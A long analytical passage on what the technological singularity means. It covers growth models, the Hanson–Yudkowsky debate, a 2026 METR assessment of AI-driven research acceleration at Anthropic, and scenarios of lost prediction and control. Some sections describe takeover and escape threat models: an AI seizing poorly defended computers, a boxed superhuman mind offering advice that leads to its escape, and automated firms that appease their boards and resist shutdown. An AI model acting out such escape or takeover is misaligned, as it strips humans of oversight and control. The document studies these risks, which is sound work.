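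The break came earlier in some countries. Alexander puts it around 1900 for Britain, and in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson discusses why growth has not increased since 1880. In the models that Davidson finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so the population has to grow exponentially to keep growth steady. Growth accelerates in these models only if higher output leads to more people.

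The same explanation suggests how the acceleration could resume. If AI systems can do research, money can buy more researchers again, because a richer society can build and run more machines. The AI systems that Ord lists already do some of this work. Alexander notes that the machines would not need to be much smarter than humans if their number could grow with the economy. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. A restarted loop would satisfy the process reading without a superhuman mind, but would depend on machines doing the work that growing populations once did.

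### Was the Industrial Revolution a singularity?

If the singularity is a period of accelerating change, it may already have happened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi claims in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that it was the "long nineteenth century" and was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi argues that this period had the features people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, life changed beyond recognition, distance mattered far less, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies also spread across the world as vast systems for processing information. They calculate constantly but are not intelligent in the way that people are.

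The post is a few paragraphs long and offers no data, and Shalizi introduces the idea as semi-crank. But Roodman's test supports it, since world product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was well above the level expected from earlier growth. Even Garfinkel, who distrusts most of the older figures, is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. The growth data would change Shalizi's idea only by moving the end of the period from 1918 to about 1960.

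Alexander gives the best reason for doubt. The Industrial Revolution doesn't show up on his graph of doubling times. Following Christiano, he suggests that total output stayed on its old path while its effect on ordinary life changed. Before about 1650, extra output in England led to more people, who stayed about as poor as before. Later the economy grew faster than the population could, so people became richer. On this account, income per person would show a sharp break even though total output doesn't. Roodman's result is evidence against the claim about total output, although it depends on some of the same doubtful figures.

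If Shalizi is right about the acceleration, the process reading fits something that has already happened. That doesn't make the reading wrong, though some people would reject it because they expect the singularity to be in the future. Ulam wrote about human affairs no longer being able to go on in the form we know, and for farm workers' grandchildren who grew up in factory towns, the way of life their grandparents knew had already ended.

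A more serious problem is that the process reading also fits the rise of farming and, on Veitas and Weinbaum's account, everything since the first stone tools. They suggest that people in the Scientific Revolution may also have felt that they lived in a time of accelerating change. A period of 2.5 million years is too long to be a turning point, so the process reading needs a threshold for how much growth must speed up, and in how short a time.

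One possible threshold is a fixed rate of growth. Open Philanthropy was interested in AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times as fast as now. That threshold would exclude the Industrial Revolution, since even the doubling of world product from 2000 to 2019 required less than 4% growth a year. But a threshold of ten times the current rate depends on when it is set. A Roman setting it when the economy was doubling every 900 years would have chosen less than 1% a year, which the modern economy passed long ago.

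A relative threshold, such as growth becoming at least ten times faster within 500 years, is fairer because it treats every era alike. The Industrial Revolution easily passes this test, since the economy now grows more than forty times as fast as it did in Hanson's farming era. Whether farming passes depends on figures that nobody trusts. With a threshold like this, Shalizi's example does not refute the process reading, but supporters of that reading should accept that one singularity has already happened, though they can still predict another. *Vico's Singularity* goes further and treats today's debates about the singularity as footnotes to the confusion that the Industrial Revolution caused.

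By this standard, another tenfold rise in the growth rate would be a new singularity even if no machine were more intelligent than a person. Building a machine more intelligent than everyone alive would not count as one if growth stayed at 4% a year.

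## One laboratory or the whole economy: where the feedback loop runs

A feedback loop can run through the whole world economy, as it did when better farming fed more people, who then had more ideas. It could also run almost entirely inside one company, whose AI helps build the company's next AI. Neither version needs a single superhuman mind. The two versions differ in how many people and firms must take part, and in who would hold power afterwards.

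### Hanson, Yudkowsky and UberTool

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky defended the local version. Häggström (2013) summarizes his scenario as an intelligence explosion that enables one AI to take over the world within perhaps weeks or even hours.

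Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Toolmakers use tools, so some sets of tools improve one another, and UberTool believes it has found a set that does so extraordinarily well. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements for its own developers, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

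Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team spent years building such tools, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. It had the key ideas long before anyone else, but its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect more from a single AI mind or a small team of them.

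Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap shrinks when firms buy from one another, because the winner's suppliers gain too. It also shrinks when rivals can find out what the leader is doing, and shared standards make copying easier. It widens when earlier wins help a firm win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. He thought information had come to leak much more easily over the history of life. The form of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every other, whereas farming and industry spread with far less inequality between the winners and the rest.

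Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, most importantly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart shared with fellow scientists. Many people can use the same design, but only one can control a given computer. An AI that seized poorly defended computers across the Internet could defend them against other AIs.

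Yudkowsky's report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which the book reprints, returns to the problem with a puzzle about countries. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country should pull further and further ahead, yet others keep catching up. The obvious reason is that ideas and goods cross borders. Better brains did not spread this way, because our ancestors had no means of trading them to chimpanzees. The main question is therefore whether improvements to AI are more like improvements to tools, which others can buy or copy, or more like improvements to brains.

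### How much a head start is worth

In Bostrom's scenario, the leading project could take control because it would have a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning technological and other advantages large enough to let it dominate the world completely. Whether a project gains this advantage depends largely on how its lead over its nearest rival compares with the time AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A lead of months is enough if the transition takes days, but probably not if it takes decades. If the transition takes months or a few years, the project may or may not gain the advantage.

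In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider a transition of minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and a new leading model takes about three months to train. In a slower transition, the value of a head start depends on the pace of progress, which they measure by effective compute, or computing power adjusted for improvements in software. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year in the years before 2025, so a six-month lead meant having about three times as much of it. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would mean having ten times as much, and if it were ten times as fast, 100,000 times as much.

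By their rule of thumb, a thousandfold increase in effective compute produces a jump in ability as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A six-month lead would therefore grow from about a sixth of such a jump to more than one and a half jumps. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to dominate rivals, and a rival that could copy the leader's methods would close much of the gap. But the calculation shows how an ordinary commercial lead could become a strategic one without the leader doing anything new.

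### Three loops and three explosions

Davidson and his co-authors distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other techniques that make AI better. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and do the mining and transport the factories need.

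They expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the necessary training data from their own work. Chip research should come later, because much of its know-how passes from master to apprentice in other companies and its experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production should come last, because robotics has progressed relatively slowly. Each later feedback loop adds to the earlier ones, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion.

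| Explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research, such as the work of one company's technical staff | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months, to make a stock of new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
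| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and all labour in chip production | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10²³-fold |

The chances depend on whether doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. If it does, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. For software, the central estimate is that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 doublings of output, a 2.3-fold increase. The range is 0.4 to 3.6 doublings, and at the low end output rises by only about a third. The central estimate is only slightly above the threshold of 1, as Tadepalli's ratio was in a different model. Factories meet the condition more easily because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and output more than doubles if they also improve their own design. None of the chances accounts for regulation or conflict.

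Each broader feedback loop involves more firms. In a software explosion, one company could in principle do everything with the chips it already has. Davidson and his co-authors think this would most likely happen in the United States and could concentrate power in a single company. An AI-technology explosion would also need Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines that print them, along with important suppliers in South Korea and Japan. A full-stack explosion would also involve miners, builders and power companies, and perhaps China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly. AI would replace much of the workforce in these firms, but their owners would still control the factories and mines and could bargain over their use.

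The most local explosion is thus the fastest but also the least likely to keep accelerating. On these figures, there is a roughly 40% chance that progress accelerates only after chip research or chip production has become part of the feedback loop. Davidson and his co-authors describe one such case, a gradual scenario in which progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only after years of industrial expansion. Someone who is confident that AI will accelerate its own development can therefore still doubt that this will happen inside one laboratory.

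### Ordinary jobs or research jobs?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect the main effects of AI to occur far outside any laboratory. In their 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they dispute the view that AI will change the economy mainly by automating research and development. They attribute that view to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

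Erdil and Barnett reply that research and development has accounted for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity. They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. Besides reasoning, most of a researcher's tasks require the ability to act independently, handle images and other kinds of data, and stay coherent over a long project. By the time AI can do all this, it will also be able to do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total than research, so most of the value should come from using AI throughout the economy.

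This argument is about economic value and the argument for a software explosion is about speed, so both could be right. Because AI research is a small industry, a feedback loop inside it might add little to world output for a while and still produce the systems that later automate everything else. The 20% figure also comes from a period when the number of researchers grew slowly, so it is weak evidence about a world where that number could grow tenfold in a year.

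The argument about difficulty is a stronger objection to the idea that the feedback loop runs inside one laboratory. If AI can't automate research until it can automate most jobs, no laboratory will have long to run the loop alone before everyone else's work changes too. But AI can speed up research without automating all of it, and by the end of 2026 there was evidence that it did.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

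The evaluator METR studied Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and headcount, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

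METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this figure uncertain too and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times.

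The result depends on the method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone also fit another explanation, in which ability jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

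METR gives reasons why it may have overestimated or underestimated the acceleration. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But some growth rates may have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real use. The index also has no natural unit, so the acceleration might disappear on a different scale. Chalmers conceded the same about an intelligence explosion.

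Anthropic's safety policy committed the company in advance to a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI, as opposed to more computing power, must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

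A measured 1.9 can't settle whether the speedup has reached the threshold of 2, since the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Earlier documents also put the figure close to 2. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in a private version of the same document that the true figure might be above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

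The headline figure of 1.9 is public, but readers can't check most of the reasons for crediting AI with most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing, and it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR takes no payment for such work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to their models.

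### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and an increase in one person's productivity isn't the same as an increase in the company's. Cotra offers an explanation for the difference between 12 and 1.9, which still needs one.

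Progress in AI comes from computing power and better software. If only software progress speeds up, it must more than double its pace to double the overall pace. Davidson and colleagues put recent annual growth at 4.2-fold for computing power and threefold for algorithms, or about 12.6-fold together. Doubling the overall pace means squaring that factor, to about 159. With computing power still growing 4.2-fold, algorithms would have to improve about 38-fold a year, which is 3.3 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's estimate is two to three times.

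Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and experiments E matter equally:

software progress = L^½ × E^½

If E stays the same, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour, so a speed-up of two to three requires four to nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her guess to about ten. This is close to the 12 in the polls, but the match depends on labour's exponent. If it were two-thirds instead of one-half, tripling progress would take only about five times as much labour.

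A third estimate is based on the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that on standard economic assumptions this increase more than doubles a researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

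If individual gains are anywhere near these estimates, much of the extra work is being wasted because of bottlenecks, mainly the wait for experiments. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and was not confident in the result.

### Who was right in 2008?

The years since the debate have favoured each side on different points.

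| Point in dispute | What has happened | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Does progress need a few insights or many? | Companies combine many software improvements with ever more computing power | Hanson |
| Does the leader depend on suppliers? | AI companies need chips from a supply chain that spans several countries | Hanson |
| Does a leader's output speed up its own work? | AI probably causes most of Anthropic's current acceleration | Yudkowsky |
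| Can a leader gain by keeping its best tools? | Anthropic's staff work with models that nobody outside can use | Yudkowsky |
| Do improvements leak? | Rivals could use Anthropic's methods, so it hides them | Each in part |
| How fast does the loop run? | Progress at one company has roughly doubled its pace | Neither |

Its unreleased models make Anthropic more like UberTool than Engelbart ever was. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. But UberTool sells only minor patents, while Anthropic earns money from its released models and needs a great deal of it to buy computing power. An AI company that kept everything to itself would have trouble paying for the next round of development.

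Anthropic's reason for the redactions is the most revealing evidence on leaks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A roadmap would be useless to them if each company's improvements worked only in its own systems, as improvements to brains did. Hanson was therefore right that AI methods can spread like tools. But a company can slow the spread by keeping its methods secret, and it has more reason to do so when it gains more from a few months' lead.

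It is harder to judge whose prediction about speed was closer. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's picture as gradual, with many people inventing and improving technologies over decades or centuries. A company that fits two years' progress into one is moving faster than that. Yet Hanson never ruled out very fast growth, since his model of past growth allows an economy that doubles in weeks. He doubted only that one team would own it. Yudkowsky's scenario of a takeoff within weeks or hours has matched events no better so far, because each round of improvement still involves months of training on a limited stock of chips.

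### A mind, a firm or an industry?

At Anthropic, people use one model to help build the next, but no model is improving itself. Engineers tell Claude what code to write and review the result, and METR's interviewees said that research was speeding up mainly through such assistance. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The models are therefore being improved by a firm of people using tools. Even if that firm is an agent, as List would say, it contains many minds.

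That could change quickly. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation covers a longer period than the acceleration has lasted, so it could easily be wrong. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish the share of its AI research done by AI. A steady rise in that share would show that people were leaving the loop, but not that a single mind was replacing them, because the work could pass to thousands of copies that share little more than their training.

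The rest of the industry still matters, though perhaps less than it did. On the growth rates that Davidson and his co-authors use, computing power supplied about 57% of the old rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. If total progress doubled while computing power grew as before, its share would fall to about 28%. These figures cover the whole field, so they are only a rough guide to Anthropic. But they suggest that if the loop were moving into the laboratory, chips would keep arriving at the old rate while a growing part of the improvement came from work done by the laboratory's own AI.

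METR examined only Anthropic, so its findings can't show whether the company is pulling ahead of its rivals. OpenAI has also reported strong progress towards building an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. If every leading company has doubled its pace, the feedback loop is running across the industry. But if only Anthropic has, its lead grows each year by a year of its rivals' progress.

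## Defining the singularity by lost prediction or lost control

A speed-up inside one company and a speed-up across a whole industry could look much the same to outsiders. Either could leave people unable to predict or control what comes next. If the singularity is defined as that loss of prediction or control, its cause may be one mind, many minds or none.

Prediction and control are different abilities, so people could lose one decades before the other, or lose only one. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't prevent it. Someone playing chess against a computer can't foresee its moves but can switch it off.

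### A wall across the future

Vinge came to the problem as a novelist. He reports in his 1993 paper that science fiction writers who extrapolated technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead. Now their extrapolations reached it soon, and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

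1. People forecast with models of the world in which humans are the most intelligent actors.
2. Once minds greater than ours exist, their ideas will drive progress.
3. To foresee an idea in detail, a forecaster must be able to think of it.
4. Humans can't think of the ideas that a much greater mind would have.
5. So our models will fail once such minds are at work.

The fourth step depends on how the greater mind differs from ours. Vinge's "weak superhumanity" is much the same as Bostrom's speed superintelligence. People with a record of such a mind's thoughts could follow them, but only later. Strong superhumanity, like Bostrom's quality superintelligence, is a difference in kind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If strongly superhuman minds are as far above us as we are above dogs, extra time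 won't help us understand them.

The comparison with dogs may exaggerate the gap. Nobody can explain a tax return to a dog, because dogs have no language for it, but people can often understand in general terms what they could never have discovered. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does, such as the complete design of an airliner. Even dogs can often predict some of what people do, such as when their owners will come home.

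Vinge doesn't treat the future after the singularity as completely unpredictable. He predicts that superhuman minds would create still greater ones on ever shorter timescales. He also writes that people are free to set the initial conditions, which he compares to starting an avalanche with a small push. Choosing those conditions carefully would be pointless if nobody could foresee anything about their results. His argument is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of what such minds would invent, but not to give up on forecasting altogether.

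### Chess players and share prices

A weaker mind can still predict some things about a stronger one. In Yudkowsky's chess example, a weaker player can't foresee Deep Blue's moves, but she can predict who will win. The result gets easier to predict as the gap in skill widens. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%.

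The weaker player can do this because she knows what her opponent wants. If people knew that a superhuman system wanted to cure malaria and had the means, they could predict the end of malaria without knowing how it would come about. If they didn't know its goals, they couldn't predict the result either. So Vinge's wall depends both on the difference in intelligence and on how well people understand what the greater minds are trying to do.

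Greater intelligence also makes a difference only where there is room to improve on human performance. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which anyone can learn a perfect strategy, so a superhuman mind could play no better than a careful child. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer in our universe could find it by searching every line of play, so there is room to improve on human play. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best that any mind could do in the world at large, but he can't rule it out.

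Prediction can also fail without a superior intelligence, as it does in markets. Nobody can reliably predict whether a share price will rise tomorrow. If many traders expected it to rise, they would buy today, and the price would go up at once. Tomorrow's change depends mostly on news that nobody has yet. This does not require any trader to be more intelligent than the forecasters, and the market as a whole has no plan for them to discover.

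A failure to predict is poor evidence of superior minds, and it is too common to define a singularity, since share prices were hard to predict long before computers. A definition based on lost prediction needs a large change in what people can foresee. For example, forecasts on many subjects that used to be useful for twenty years might become useless after one. The definition also needs to specify whose forecasts count, because engineers inside an AI company may know what its next model can do while everyone else is guessing.

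### A simulated society that speeds up

Even a large change might be hard to notice. Hutter imagines a society of software agents in a virtual world, perhaps scans of human brains in surroundings much like ours. The agents run faster and faster, but their clocks and weather speed up by exactly the same amount.

Hutter quotes an argument by Yudkowsky about how quickly such a speed-up would happen. If computers double in speed every two years, and the researchers who improve them are programs running on those computers, the speed should double every two years of the researchers' own time. The first doubling then takes two years by an outside clock, the second takes one year and the third takes six months.

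| Speed compared with the start | Time passed outside | Time passed inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 times | 3 years | 4 years |
| 16 times | 3 years 9 months | 8 years |
| About 1,000 times | 4 years, less a day and a half | 20 years |
| About 1 million times | 4 years, less 2 minutes | 40 years |

If the speed-up continued on this timetable without end, the insiders would experience an infinite future within four years of outside time. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent that, but the speed-up could become very large before it reached those limits.

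Outsiders would first see the inhabitants speed up. For a while the outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind. At a thousand times the original speed, one day's recording would take nearly three years to watch. Later their equipment would be too slow to record events, and they could measure only overall quantities. Information inside might also look like noise, because perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. The insiders could slow down to talk to the outsiders, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information. Hutter doubts that the outsiders would still associate what they saw with intelligence.

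The insiders would notice nothing, because their thoughts would speed up exactly as much as their surroundings. If they had a window onto our world, they would see it slow down and almost stop, but the people in it would seem no less intelligent. Similarly, if the extra computing power went into more inhabitants instead of faster ones, the society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but no individual would experience an explosion of intelligence.

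Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. When the whole society speeds up uniformly, there is certainly an explosion of speed. But Hutter argues that speed differs from intelligence, and nobody inside has become any better at thinking per year of their own life. If a singularity is defined by lost prediction or control, the answer depends on the observer. The outsiders can no longer follow or predict what the society does, so a singularity has happened for them but not for the insiders.

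The example also shows that outsiders can lose the ability to predict the society without losing control of it. If the whole society runs on a fixed stock of computers in one building, the outsiders may have no idea what it is doing and still be able to cut off the electricity. Hutter contrasts this with an outward explosion, in which the society turns more and more matter into computers. People would then have to compete with it for resources, and he expects them to lose.

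### Falling through the horizon

Nick Bostrom thinks people might not be able to tell exactly when they had entered the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that in 2026 he compared this to falling into a black hole. At some point the traveller crosses the event horizon and can never return, yet everything nearby seems the same as before.

Yudkowsky had used the same horizon to illustrate a limit on prediction. Bostrom's traveller might know exactly what lies ahead but can no longer go back, which is a loss of control.

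Bostrom's comparison means that ordinary daily life is no evidence of whether the crossing is ahead of us or behind us. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", but that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. Bostrom's traveller would feel that way after the crossing, but so would someone nowhere near a horizon.

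The feeling that history has reached a critical point is equally unreliable, because every point on an exponential curve gives that impression, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. But that requires someone who can still understand what happened, and Hutter's outsiders, left with a few overall measurements, might never work out when they lost track.

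### Control lost to nobody in particular

The most familiar picture of lost control is a machine taking over. Vinge argued that a superhuman mind could not be confined for long. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of planning by the prisoner would take about five minutes of the masters' time. Eventually, he thought, the prisoner would offer "helpful advice" that incidentally led to escape.

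Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how people could lose control without any such prisoner in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times. To stop one person from going, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person alone.

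Critch then tells several versions of a story about a "production web". In one, companies start using software to do managers' work. Those that automate make faster and better deals, so the rest must follow or fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until together they can run without people. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they do any harm. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

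In another version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules grow faster, so the strict ones relax their rules or lose influence. All the versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. This pressure works as a control loop by rewarding faster production and eliminating slower production, including human production. He advises against treating such a process as an agent.

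Competition alone doesn't explain the outcomes in these stories, however. It limits what a company can waste, but a fully automated company could be as efficient as its rivals and still pay its profits to human shareholders, who could spend them on keeping farmland and water. Critch's companies go wrong partly because their real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. If owners could inspect and correct these objectives, the same pressure to automate might leave people rich and still in charge.

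### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the idea from companies to society as a whole. Its premise is that economies, cultures and states have served human interests reasonably well because they needed human participation. AI could remove that need.

In the economy, companies replace workers with cheaper AI and later hand over decisions about what to produce and where to invest. People lose their wages and also their influence, because an employer who doesn't need workers has little reason to fear a strike. The economy can then keep growing without making people better off.

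People used to make the culture they consumed. AI now produces a growing share of the stories, arguments and images they see, and perhaps of their companionship. AI systems produce far more than any human and can test which material holds attention. Some of the most effective material may exploit human weaknesses.

States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, so even rulers who cared little about their citizens had to keep many of them willing to cooperate. A government that taxes automated companies and uses automated officials could do without that cooperation. It might be very effective and still leave citizens no real way to take part.

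Each change makes the others harder to resist. Automated industries can pay for political influence and persuasive media, and a government that depends on their taxes will hesitate to restrain them. Anyone who holds back loses ground to competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could become effectively irreversible even if no machine seizes power and every step looks reasonable to whoever takes it.

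The starting claim is plausible but hard to test. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but have considerable influence because they vote and own property, so people can keep some power after an economy stops needing their labour. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on millions of other citizens, and nobody has seen a state that needs none of its people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. The account describes a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people have repeatedly organised to resist or redirect technologies. People also respond to what they believe is coming. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could similarly set off conflicts before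 any machine was powerful enough to justify that fear. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near.

If Jedlička is right, a steady loss of human control becomes less likely, but the future becomes harder to predict, because trends may branch or reverse when people react to them. Human resistance that preserved control could therefore cause the loss of prediction that is the other half of the effect reading.

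### Would good advisers be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to notice the drift and stop it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that a coup by AI might be too fast to stop once it became visible, but a gradual loss of influence gives people time to study it as it develops. Unless AI is severely misaligned, people will also have much better help than they have now, because they can use powerful AI to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore suggests leaving much of the work until later.

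On this view, people would have to be surprisingly careless to give away their power. A loyal AI adviser could warn a voter that a proposed law would leave her without influence in ten years, or tell a shareholder that a company's managers were hiding its real aims. People who control organisations also have good reason to want honest AI inside them. If some organisations still behaved badly, others could take them to court, and voters could change the rules.

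*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* uses climate change as its main example, comparing the scientific consensus to a report from an oracle. Governments have had detailed warnings of the consequences but have not cooperated enough to prevent them. An AI adviser could improve the warning without removing the conflicts of interest that block action. Powerful groups could also use AI to sway public opinion or to make others depend on them economically. The advisers may come too late, since an AI good enough to guide ordinary people through politics may also be good enough to take away most of their power.

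Advisers that are both loyal and law-abiding pose a further difficulty. One might explain that only a drastic reform of the government would help, but then decline to help organise it if the government had outlawed such opposition.

The climate example is fair, because there too each country gains by letting others bear the cost. But it is weaker evidence that advice achieves nothing, since warnings have led governments to take some action on emissions. Advisers would probably help most where people lose influence without noticing. They would help less in Critch's third story, where governments see the problem but still relax their rules because their neighbours have.

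Advice is also useful only while people can still act on it. Suppose people would give up at most a fifth of their income to shut down automated companies, and these companies' share of income starts at zero and rises by four percentage points a year. After five years, a shutdown would cost more than people were willing to pay. As Bostrom's comparison suggests, the fifth year would feel no different from the fourth. The Week quotes the scientist Gary Marcus as saying that people can still shut AI off if they want to. He may be right, but each year of dependence makes them less willing to do so.

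Hutter compares this situation to a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but lacks the engines. Whether the ship has passed the point of no return depends on what one counts as possible. Someone who thinks societies can choose freely will put that point later than someone who thinks market forces will determine the outcome.

### Whose control?

The effect reading defines the singularity without specifying what kind of agent causes it. Vinge's prisoner, Critch's competing companies and a panic about AI could all cause the same loss. This definition lets people recognise the loss before they agree on its cause, but anyone who wants to prevent it has to consider which agents could cause it. Critch considers two kinds of remedy valuable. One is to make sure that every powerful agent strongly prefers not to push humans aside, and the other is to reduce the competitive pressure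 on all of them. Only the first would do much about Vinge's prisoner, who has no competitors.

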